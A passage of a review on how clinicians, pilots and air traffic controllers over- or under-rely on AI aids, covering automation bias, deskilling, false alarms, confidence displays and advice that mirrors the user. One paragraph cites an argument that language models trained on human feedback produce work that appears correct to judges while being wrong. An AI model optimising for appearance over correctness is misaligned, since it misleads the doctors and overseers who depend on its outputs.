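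Relative to where each group started, however, experience did help. Wrong advice led the students to abandon about half of the answers they had initially gotten right, and the most experienced doctors to abandon about a third. Right advice corrected about 45% of the students' mistakes and 55% of the experienced doctors'. The experienced doctors were therefore modestly better at both rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice, which stubbornness alone would not explain.

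The Swedish participants, at all levels, gave up right answers far more often than the dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues. When the fictitious AI contradicted a right answer, they abandoned it in 174 of 322 cases (54%), compared with 14% for the dermatologists. Specialist knowledge may explain some of this gap. But the Swedish participants diagnosed each photograph afresh in the second round, so some of their answers would have changed anyway. The three photographs with wrong advice were also harder to diagnose than the rest, even without AI.

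### Where the pattern breaks down

Novices do not always gain the most from AI help. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers in 2021. Each was meant to judge three sets of X-rays of the arm or hand, first alone, then with a heat map and finally with the AI's diagnosis. The AI was right for only 12 of the 21 sets in the experiment.

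Students said that the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds in 33% of cases, compared with 19% for radiographers, but they benefited less from it. Students' accuracy rose by 13 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by about 10 when it was wrong. Radiographers' accuracy rose by 15 points and fell by about 4. These gaps are only suggestive, because the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy and many participants looked at the X-rays on a phone, but they are in the same direction as the Swedish results.

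Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found a much larger difference in a much smaller sample. They asked 21 clinicians, about half still in training, to decide from written records whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. For half the records, an AI underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. Clinicians decided correctly in 62.5% of cases when the AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

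Only ten decisions followed a wrong suggestion. Trainees got all four of theirs wrong, whereas fully trained clinicians got four of their six right. One of the two records with a wrong suggestion also contained a sentence, left in by mistake, stating that the child had autism. Four of the six clinicians who read that record with the AI still decided that the child did not have autism, as did three of the six who read it without the AI. Some of them may have missed the sentence regardless of the AI.

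Specialists can gain as much as anyone when the cases are hard enough. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 emergency department doctors in Türkiye. Ten of the patients had a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), and in five it was hard to see.

Without the AI, emergency medicine specialists recognised 63% of the subtle cases. After seeing the AI's marks, they recognised the condition or said they would order a CT scan in 92% of them. General practitioners went from 50% to 80%. In terms of the calculation above, the specialists were experts on the average X-ray but still had many mistakes to correct on the subtle ones.

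These gains are best-case figures. Cırıl and colleagues showed doctors only correct AI outputs, so their experiment did not test who would have caught an error. They also counted a case as caught if the doctor recognised it at the start or ordered a scan later, so the count could only go up.

Two trials of AI in colonoscopy disagree about who benefits. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* describes a Danish trial with 795 patients, in which experts found adenomas in 59.9% of patients when they used AI and 47.3% when they did not. Non-experts did not improve significantly. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial in which AI raised the detection rate of inexperienced doctors from 31.9% to 39.5% but had no measurable effect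 on the rate of experienced ones.

Both trials used the same AI product and separated the groups at 1,000 colonoscopies. But the Danish trial counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian trial counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres. If the AI mainly helped experts find very small growths, only the Danish trial would have shown the benefit.

A hospital therefore can't use seniority alone to decide who may safely work with an aid. It would need to know how well its staff do on the particular task, especially on the cases the AI gets wrong.

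### Attitudes, confidence and personality

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, expected people who like AI to follow it more, but did not find this. They gave 105 physicians a 20-item questionnaire on attitudes to AI and asked how reliable they had found the AI in the experiment. Physicians with positive attitudes tended to rate the AI as more reliable, but neither measure had a significant effect on how they treated the patients it had classified. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people's automatic attitudes may differ from the ones they report. A sample of this size could also have missed a small effect.

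Stated opinions can be a poor guide to behaviour in other ways. In the pneumothorax experiment, 81% of the doctors said that AI could reduce unnecessary CT scans in emergency departments. Yet after seeing the AI's output, the doctors intended to order a scan in 27% of cases, up from 8%. Most of the extra scans would have been for patients who did have a pneumothorax, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. But a hospital that relied on the survey answers to plan its scanner capacity would have underestimated demand.

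Users' expectations about a product may matter more than their general attitudes, though the evidence is mostly what users told researchers. Many of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss as little as possible, and they worried little about aneurysms it might overlook. That belief makes omission errors more likely, because radiologists who hold it are reassured by an unmarked scan.

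Familiarity with older tools could have the opposite effect. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study in mammography, recorded each participant's past use of detection software because a senior radiologist had warned that many colleagues had had bad experiences with it and might distrust a new system. Pedersen and colleagues similarly speculate that the experienced endoscopists in Norway gained nothing because they were less enthusiastic about software meant to improve their performance. They did not measure enthusiasm, so they could not test this explanation.

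Users' confidence in their own judgment is a weak safeguard against being misled. In the aneurysm experiment, readers had confidently called most of the spots clear without AI that they rated as more suspicious with it. In the Swedish experiment, wrong advice reduced accuracy on the three photographs from 41% to 25%, but average confidence stayed at 3.2 on a six-point scale.

When the trainees in the autism study used the AI, their average confidence rose from 0.70 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, while their accuracy fell from 65% to 55%. The study was so small that the drop could easily be chance, but there was no sign of an improvement to justify the extra confidence.

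Hedman and colleagues also found that men working alone were more confident than women but no more accurate. With AI, women reached 77% accuracy and men 73%, apparently because men more often kept a wrong answer after the AI suggested the right one. This would fit the idea that overconfidence leads to under-reliance, but the researchers did not test whether confidence caused the difference.

The effect of personality is even harder to assess. Bach and colleagues gave personality as an example of a user characteristic in their list of seven factors, but the aneurysm, ear infection, radiography, autism and pneumothorax experiments did not measure it, so their results don't justify using personality tests to choose staff for AI-assisted work.

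### First impressions and visible errors

People often trust an aid before they have any evidence about it. In a study by Rainey and colleagues, participants rated their trust in AI from 0 (no trust) to 5 (absolute trust) before seeing any output. Students averaged 4.1 and qualified radiographers 3.9. By the end of the study, after up to three sets of X-rays, the averages had fallen to 3.4 and 3.2.

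The researchers never told participants which of the AI's answers were wrong, so their trust must have fallen because of what they could see for themselves, such as a diagnosis they disagreed with or a heat map that highlighted an irrelevant part of the image. Dropouts may also explain some of the fall in trust, as 16 of the 94 participants did not give a final rating.

Trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points among both students and radiographers, which was the right direction because the AI was correct only 57% of the time. But wrong advice reduced the students' accuracy more than twice as much as the radiographers'. Trusting the system less overall evidently did not help the students recognize which answers to reject.

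A good first impression might have the opposite effect and make users slow to notice later errors. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues showed five correct examples before the first session to build trust. Both then found that users followed wrong advice. But neither team had a comparison group that saw errors from the start, so we can't tell how much the good start contributed. Starting with correct advice does make the experiments more realistic, because a hospital is unlikely to introduce a system that fails in its first week.

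### Do users learn from outcomes?

In principle, a doctor could discover an AI's errors by watching what happens to patients. Vinas and colleagues tested this in two experiments where physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

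The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 different physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

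| | Drug works equally well for all | Drug works for nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "high sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both types | 50 | 0 |

The physicians in the first experiment withheld a useful drug from many patients because of a meaningless label. Those in the second gave a useless drug to more than half of their patients and ended up believing that it worked. Only the first group rated the AI's reliability. After seeing 60 outcomes that contradicted the AI, they rated it 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable".

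Part of the explanation may be that following the advice makes the evidence against it harder to see. At the average rates in the first experiment, a physician would see 19 of about 27 treated "high sensitivity" patients recover, and 12 of about 17 treated "low sensitivity" patients. The recovery rates are the same, but anyone who remembers the number of successes will think the drug works better in the first group. In the second experiment, a typical physician left only six or seven "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show clearly that such patients recovered just as often without the drug.

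Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and doctors normally have good reason to follow established classifications. The first experiment also had too few patients (60) to rule out a moderate difference between the two types. The physicians' judgments in the second experiment are harder to excuse, because they rated the drug well above zero even though treated and untreated patients recovered equally often.

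Members of the public behaved much the same way in an earlier version of the experiment, so medical training seems to have offered little protection. The results can't show whether a label is more persuasive when it comes from an AI, because no group of physicians saw the same classification from a human.

Doctors in practice have more information about each patient than participants had in these experiments, but they often learn the outcome late, or somebody else learns it instead. Even immediate, explicit feedback does not reliably prevent people from accepting wrong advice. Participants in the study by Choudhury and colleagues received such feedback after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

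### Do skills fade?

If an aid does part of the work for long enough, its users may become worse at doing that part themselves. The main clinical evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study compared how often doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas in colonoscopies done without AI, before and after the centres began to use it.

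Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they began using it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when they worked without it. The 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication.

Budzyń and colleagues used existing records rather than randomly assigning doctors or centres to start using AI, so anything else that changed at about the same time could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres began using AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. New technology also tends to change how a clinic works in other ways.

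Michigan Public (2025) reports a suggestion that a difference in patients' average age could also explain the result. Age matters because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. But HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news outlet, reports that the odds were still 31% lower after exposure to AI when adjusted for age and sex. This makes age a less likely explanation, although an adjustment that splits patients only at 60 could leave some of the effect of age in the result.

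Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that after AI was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used it. Doctors therefore could not reserve it for difficult patients, which makes it fairer to compare examinations with and without AI in that period. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI and 22.4% when they did not. Before AI was introduced, they had found them in 28.4%.

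That figure has two possible explanations. The doctors may have lost some skill, with the AI making up for only half of the loss. Or something unrelated to AI, such as a heavier workload, may have reduced detection with or without the AI, while the AI helped a little as usual. The published rates alone are not enough to tell which is right.

The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues found no loss of skill. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment. The margins of error were also narrow enough to make a drop as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely in either group, though the two studies measured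 detection differently.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the disagreement. They tested doctors after removing the AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Any effect of the AI may have been strongest while doctors were still using it and worn off after it was removed. If so, "deskilling" would be misleading, and "a change in attention" would describe the effect better.

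Eye-tracking studies make that plausible. Pedersen and colleagues cite one in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was helping to detect polyps. In the British mammography study described earlier, readers looked less often and more briefly at cancers that the AI had failed to mark, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Someone who gets used to scanning less of the image might keep doing so when the AI is off.

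The difference may also arise because the experienced doctors in Norway never relied on the AI enough to lose skill, since they did not benefit from it even while using it. The trial is also less reassuring about beginners than its size suggests. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, and any loss of skill could be hidden by the improvement beginners normally make with practice.

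Pedersen and colleagues also cite a Japanese study that tracked adenoma detection for three years and found that it did not decline in colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. That study has the same weakness, because the doctors might also have improved if they had never used AI.

This evidence makes a loss of doctors' unaided performance plausible but does not establish it. Sánchez reaches a similar view and treats before-and-after comparisons like the Polish one as grounds for further research. Such a loss would matter most where an aid can fail or become unavailable, because patients then depend on the doctor's own skill.

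### What training can do

Many doctors have had no training in how to use AI. Marcin Romańczyk, who co-led the Polish study, told Michigan Public that doctors learned from books and teachers and that "no one told us how to use AI". The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has since published a curriculum on using AI. Leroy and colleagues recommend that hospitals teach staff about AI before introducing a system like theirs. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that teaching users how a system reaches its conclusions and making them feel accountable for their decisions could help.

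The studies behind these proposals did not test whether training works, and the closest experiments are not very encouraging. Skitka's explicit warnings reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice still lowered the scores of physicians who had taken a course beforehand, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

A fair test would randomly assign users to training and then measure both over-reliance and under-reliance. A course made up mainly of warnings could reduce over-reliance just by making people reject more advice, good and bad. If it made the dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues more sceptical, for example, it would worsen their main problem, under-reliance.

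Better training in the task itself may be at least as useful as training about AI. The experienced doctors in the Swedish ear infection study had no special knowledge of the AI system, which was fictitious, but they still made better use of its advice than the students did. Hedman and colleagues therefore call for more teaching on how to diagnose ear infections, which would also help when no AI is available.

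Regular practice without the aid may not be enough to keep skills from fading. In the Polish study, doctors still performed 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If AI caused the drop in detection, working unaided almost half of the time did not prevent it.

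## Which properties of the AI's output change what users do?

Two users with the same experience may treat an aid differently if one user's version is wrong more often, raises more false alarms or phrases its advice as an order. Designers at least partly control most of these properties. Researchers can vary them one at a time, which makes their effects easier to isolate than those of personality or attitude.

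### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Checking an answer takes effort but helps only when the answer is wrong. If an AI errs once in 100 cases, a user who checks every output will do 99 checks that change nothing for each one that helps. People also tend to miss things they rarely encounter, even when looking for them.

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) had online participants look for a perfect T among similar shapes. Simulated AI output drew a box around any T it had supposedly found, and was correct in 50% to 95% of images, depending on the group.

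More accurate output raised overall scores. But when the AI put a box around a shape that was not a T, participants whose AI was 95% accurate were significantly less likely to notice than those whose AI was 50% accurate, although they only had to look inside the box to check. In a follow-up experiment where every error was a false alarm, 5 participants accepted all or nearly all of the wrong boxes when the AI was 70% accurate, and 11 did when it was 90% accurate. Participants who accepted a wrong box answered faster than those who rejected one, which suggests that they had not looked closely.

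The pattern did not hold throughout. When two-thirds of the AI's errors were false alarms and the rest were misses, participants caught more of the false alarms when the AI was 90% accurate than when it was 70% accurate. The 95% group also saw only two errors of each type, so its result rests on few observations per person.

Even if users catch a smaller share of rare errors, a more accurate AI usually leaves fewer errors in total. Suppose one AI is wrong in 30 cases out of 100 and its users miss 40% of the errors, while another is wrong in 5 and its users miss 60%. The first leaves 12 errors uncorrected and the second leaves 3. A hospital should prefer the second AI, but it should expect human reviewers to catch a smaller share of that AI's errors.

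*Transparent systems, opaque results*, which summarises research on diagnostic automation, reports that people rely more on a system when it is more reliable, but that the increase is smaller than the improvement warrants. A user of a more accurate aid can therefore reject too much correct advice and also miss the occasional wrong answer.

Users can fail to become alert even when errors are common, so rarity is not the whole problem. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a good system deteriorates. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50%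 of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so participants had to reject it to answer correctly, and the over-reliance rate was 42%. Half of the participants also classified each sound before seeing the advice, and their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly over the four blocks. The overall drop therefore came from bad advice leading people away from answers they could have given alone, rather than from harder recordings.

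Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline without prompting, and only 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Participants lost some trust in the AI, but they also lost confidence in their own classifications. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves first. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because every participant saw the same figure. The collapse to zero was also much faster and more complete than most real malfunctions would be.

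Users are also more likely to catch large errors than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 29% of planted errors that were 2 points off, 41% of those 3 points off and 55% of those 4 points off. They rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, even though they often recognised its errors. Rating teaching videos is very different from flying or surgery, but a small error in a drug dose or an aircraft's heading would plausibly also be harder to notice than a large one.

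### False alarms and misses

An alerting system can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. False alarms give users a reason to respond slowly to alerts or ignore them, while misses give users a reason to check the raw data even when no alert has sounded. Alarm researchers use *compliance* to mean acting on an alert and *reliance*, more narrowly than usual, to mean being reassured by silence.

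Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots to see whether they learned these lessons. The students flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no alerts, one had perfect alerts, and two had alerts that were 60% reliable. Over the ten failures, one of the imperfect aids made three false alarms and one miss, and the other made three misses and one false alarm. The pilots knew which type of error to expect.

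| Alerts | Looking time spent on the gauges, quiet periods | Delay before first look at the gauges, busy periods | Failures detected, busy periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19 seconds | 92% |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 4.5 seconds | 100% |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 16 seconds | 42% |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 4.0 seconds | 58% |

Pilots whose aid missed failures looked at the gauges more than three times as much as pilots with perfect alerts, and still responded to an alert just as quickly. Pilots whose aid gave false alarms took 16 seconds to look, almost as long as pilots with no alerts. During busy periods, both flawed aids were worse than no aid. Despite their extra monitoring, pilots with the miss-prone aid detected fewer failures than pilots who had only the gauges.

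False alarms may make users distrust an aid's silence as well as its alarms. In Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was hard to read. One aid gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but never missed a failure, so its silence always meant the gauge was normal. Students using it still tracked the target worse during silent periods than students with a perfect aid, presumably because they didn't trust the silence and kept checking the gauge. They were also worse at distinguishing failures from normal readings than students whose aid had missed 32 failures.

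In search experiments by Matzen and colleagues, by contrast, the AI's misses did more harm than its false alarms. When the AI made many errors, participants nearly always rejected its wrong boxes, but they found fewer than 70% of the Ts it had failed to mark. People searching without AI found about 74%. When the AI was 90% accurate, participants did better if a larger share of its errors were false alarms, apparently because the false alarms kept them alert.

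Differences in the effort of checking probably explain much of the disagreement. A user can check a wrong box by looking at the marked spot, whereas an unmarked T could be anywhere in the image. The drone pilots had to leave a demanding task to read the gauges at every false alarm, and the gauges were always in the same place. Reading a mammogram is more like the search task, which fits the earlier finding that readers overlooked cancers the AI had not marked.

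Users also need to find out about an AI's misses before they can learn to check for them. In the drone experiment, the screen flashed red and an alarm sounded when a pilot had overlooked a failure for 30 seconds. Matzen and colleagues gave their participants no feedback. When most of the AI's errors were misses, participants found fewer of the unmarked Ts if the AI was 90% accurate than if it was 70% accurate. A radiologist may learn about an unmarked cancer years later, if at all, and so has little chance to develop the habit of checking that the drone pilots developed within a session.

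Driving research is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which participants ignored road hazard warnings whether the warnings were more or less reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false alarm rates. People's attitudes may also differ from their behaviour. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* cites research in which false alarms usually reduced trust less than misses did. A pharmacist may still trust an aid after an unnecessary warning about a pill but respond more slowly to the next warning.

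### Why most alerts can be false

Designers usually set alarm thresholds low because a missed emergency is worse than an unnecessary check. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and notes that most of the resulting alarms are false. This can happen even with a good detector, because the share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common the dangerous condition is (the base rate).

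Suppose a detector catches 90% of patients who are about to deteriorate and gives a false alert for 5% of those who are not. The table shows what happens when it monitors 10,000 patients.

| Patients who deteriorate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

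The detector is equally good in every row. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of real cases it catches and *f* the share of other cases that set it off:

Share of alerts that are true = (*h* × *b*) ÷ (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The first row corresponds to an experiment in which half the cases are dangerous, and the third to a ward where 1% of patients deteriorate. Nurses on that ward would see more than five false alerts for every true one and might soon ignore the detector, even if they had liked it in testing. But of the 9,415 patients who set off no alert, only 10 would deteriorate.

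A false alert is not always a reason to change the threshold. If a check takes one minute and early treatment can save a life, a 15% chance of a real problem easily justifies checking. False alerts become a problem when users stop checking, and the large number of alerts in hospitals makes that more likely.

In that case a less sensitive detector could protect more patients. Suppose the hospital raises the threshold for the ward with 100 deteriorating patients, so that the detector catches 70 of them and gives 99 false alerts, which makes 41% of alerts true. If nurses acted on half of the alerts before the change and 80% afterwards, they would reach 56 patients instead of 45. These response rates are invented. A hospital would have to measure its own, because it can't choose the best threshold from the detector's accuracy alone.

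### Does showing the AI's confidence help?

An alert either appears or doesn't, but many AI systems also produce a probability. A system is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80% of the cases it marks as 80% certain should be correct. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, warns that an interface that overstates certainty can cause automation bias. It recommends showing calibrated probabilities instead of bare yes-or-no prompts.

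A confidence display can be well calibrated without being useful. An AI that is right 80% of the time could put "80%" next to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but that wouldn't help users tell which answers to doubt. The dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues knew that their AI was about 80% accurate but still ignored most of its correct advice.

Even confidence that varies usefully between cases helps only if the user can improve on some of the AI's answers. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers. It marks 80 as 95% certain and gets 76 of them right. It marks the other 20 as 70% certain and gets 14 right. A sensible doctor would follow it on the first group and use their own judgement on the second.

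- If the doctor is right in 85% of the uncertain cases, the total rises from 90 right answers to 93.
- If those cases are hard for the doctor too, and the doctor is right in only 60% of them, the total falls to 88.

In both versions the four confident errors go through, and the display has given the doctor a reason not to look for them.

In a 2020 experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked laypeople to predict other people's incomes with help from an AI. Displaying the AI's confidence made participants follow it more selectively but did not make their final decisions more accurate. Professionals who know things the AI does not might do better, because they would have more to contribute when it is unsure.

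A confidence figure can also go out of date. The AI in the heart sound experiment came with a validation result of 96%, and nothing on the screen changed as its real accuracy fell to zero. Schlicker and colleagues recommend uncertainty indicators as one remedy but did not test any. An indicator would help only if the fault that corrupted the answers did not also corrupt the confidence estimates, or if someone outside the system compared the answers with the outcomes.

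### Instructions, descriptions and fluent text

An AI can present the same prediction as an instruction or as an observation. Adam and colleagues compared the two in 2022 by asking clinicians and laypeople how to respond to fictional mental health emergencies. The AI was biased toward sending the police when the man in crisis was Black or Muslim. Participants' decisions became biased too when the AI told them what to do, but remained largely unbiased, like those people made without AI, when it only flagged a risk of violence.

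A description leaves the user to work out what the finding means for the decision, which gives them a chance to bring in other considerations. But if softer wording reduces the influence of advice in general, it would make users less likely to follow good advice as well as bad. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, a single recommendation seemed to help physicians more than a list of options did, though its benefit could have been due to chance.

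Language models can also write a persuasive case for a wrong answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback optimises a model's work to appear correct to the people who judge it, and that on tasks that are hard to judge, the work can appear correct and still be wrong. The argument concerns AI-written research, but it applies equally to a diagnosis that a busy doctor can't easily verify.

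The recent experiments with doctors do not isolate this effect. Qazi and colleagues, for example, presented both right and wrong recommendations as fluent text, so their physicians might have done just as badly with a two-word wrong diagnosis. Columbia University's biomedical informatics department described an experiment in which a convincing rationale misled laypeople but not physicians. This suggests that expertise offers some protection. A direct test would give different groups the same wrong diagnosis as a bare label, a hesitant note or a confident paragraph.

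### Advice that matches the user's own solution

Air traffic controllers often have several safe ways to keep two aircraft apart. They can turn either one left or right, or change its speed or altitude, and each controller has their own habits. An algorithm that picks the shortest route may recommend something a controller would never have chosen. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) reports that only a few of the many decision tools developed for controllers have gone into operation, because controllers' acceptance was limited. It lists a poor match between the tools and how controllers think and work as one cause.

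*Strategic conformance* is the degree to which a system's solution and apparent reasoning match the user's. The MUFASA project, a European study of automation in air traffic control, tested its effect. Building an AI that solves problems the way a particular controller does is difficult, so the researchers used the controllers themselves (Westin, 2017, *Strategic Conformance*).

Sixteen participants from the control centre at Shannon in Ireland, three of them trainees, first resolved conflicts between aircraft in short simulated scenarios without advice, and the researchers recorded their solutions. About three weeks later, the participants returned to work with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its suggestions replayed the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and the other half were a colleague's different but safe solution. The researchers rotated the traffic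 patterns and renamed the waypoints to disguise the repetition, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

| | Controller's own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 75.0% (192 of 256) | 56.6% (145 of 256) |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Controllers also rated their agreement with their own solutions higher. Traffic mattered about as much as conformance. Controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin thinks they may not have fully evaluated the suggestions under time pressure.

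Both kinds of suggestion resolved the conflict safely, so neither accepting nor rejecting one was a mistake, and these results don't measure over-reliance or under-reliance. They show what makes advice acceptable when the alternatives are about equally good. They don't show whether controllers would also accept their own solution more readily if it were dangerous.

The controllers' 64 rejections of their own solutions are harder to explain. They might have disliked taking advice from a machine, or they might have changed their minds since the first session. Westin, Borst and Hilburn followed this up with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. In questionnaires, the experienced controllers preferred advice that supposedly came from a human. Westin's thesis reports that this preference did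 not show up in how they responded to the advice in the simulation, though only five experienced controllers took part.

The controllers' inconsistency looks like a better explanation. When Westin compared their repeated solutions to the same conflict, he found that controllers tended to keep to a general plan, such as sending one aircraft behind the other, but varied the details, such as turning left or right. A replay of a controller's earlier solution could therefore differ from what the controller wanted when they saw it.

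The benefit of conformance was small in the Swedish follow-up, so the 18-point gap at Shannon is less likely to be typical. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues), a later study of machine-learned advice, again found that conformance affected acceptance. The effect is probably real, but its size seems to depend on the traffic situation and on how well the system has captured the controller's preferences.

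A personalised aid may be easier to introduce, and Westin suggests that conformance could help most at that stage. But he also warns that conformance can raise trust and acceptance regardless of how well the system performs. Writing about AI in general, Raees and Papangelis similarly say that people may place high trust in a system that agrees with them without properly assessing its advice.

The larger problem with an aid that copies the controller is that it provides no independent check. Suppose a controller and an aid each choose a bad solution in 5% of conflicts, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be wrong in only 1 conflict in 400, and when only one was wrong, their disagreement would nearly always lead the controller to look again. If the aid copied the controller perfectly, both would be wrong in 1 conflict in 20, and they would never disagree. The hourly position plots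 on the Royal Majesty failed as a check because they were not independent either.

Agreement also discourages people from reconsidering. In the experiment by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists almost never changed a wrong answer when the AI agreed with it, though they might have kept most of those answers without AI too. An aid that imitates its user would agree with many more wrong answers, and the user would see each agreement as confirmation.

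An aid trained on a person's past decisions can also learn that person's bad habits. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) notes this problem in systems trained on human drivers, who do not always behave ideally and rarely demonstrate how to recover from a mistake. A controller's records would also contain few examples of the emergencies in which advice is most valuable.

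Designers could keep some of the benefit of personalisation by having the system first identify safe solutions without using the controller's history, then suggest the one closest to the controller's habits. If the controller's usual solution was unsafe, the aid would have to recommend an unfamiliar one. The controllers at Shannon rejected 43% of the unfamiliar suggestions they received, so the aid would be least persuasive when controllers needed a solution different from their usual one.

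## How do the interface and the order of steps change decisions?

The same advice can lead to different decisions depending on when it appears, what else is on the screen and whether the user has already formed an opinion. Designers can often change these things without retraining the AI. A detailed example comes from an experiment on diversions, the decisions pilots make when a flight can't reach its planned destination.

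### A closed airport and a full one

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built four versions of a diversion aid and tested them with 32 professional pilots from German airlines. Each pilot used one version in an Airbus A320 simulator. Every version had a map and a table of nearby airports, with details such as the weather, the runway and the fuel that would remain on arrival.

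| Version | During normal flight | After an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not available | Map and table only |
| Recommendations | Not available | Up to three recommended airports at the top of the table, with yellow and red highlights on possible problems |
| Continuous hints | Map and table with highlights | Highlights adjusted to the emergency, no recommendations |
| Both | Map and table with highlights | Recommendations and highlights |

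The recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula, not from machine learning. But the formula weighed so many criteria that pilots could hardly tell why it ranked one airport above another. The outputs of many AI systems are similarly hard to explain.

Each pilot handled an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and finally an airport closure. In the last scenario, a flight from Sharm El Sheikh to Hamburg was about an hour from landing when a power cut closed Hamburg's airport. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But other Hamburg-bound flights would be heading there too, and the aid had no traffic data. In the real closure that inspired the scenario, Hanover had filled up.

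The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what the table showed. If a pilot brought up traffic, the researchers replied that Hanover was running out of capacity. They counted a pilot who chose Hanover without considering traffic as over-relying on the AI.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
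| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

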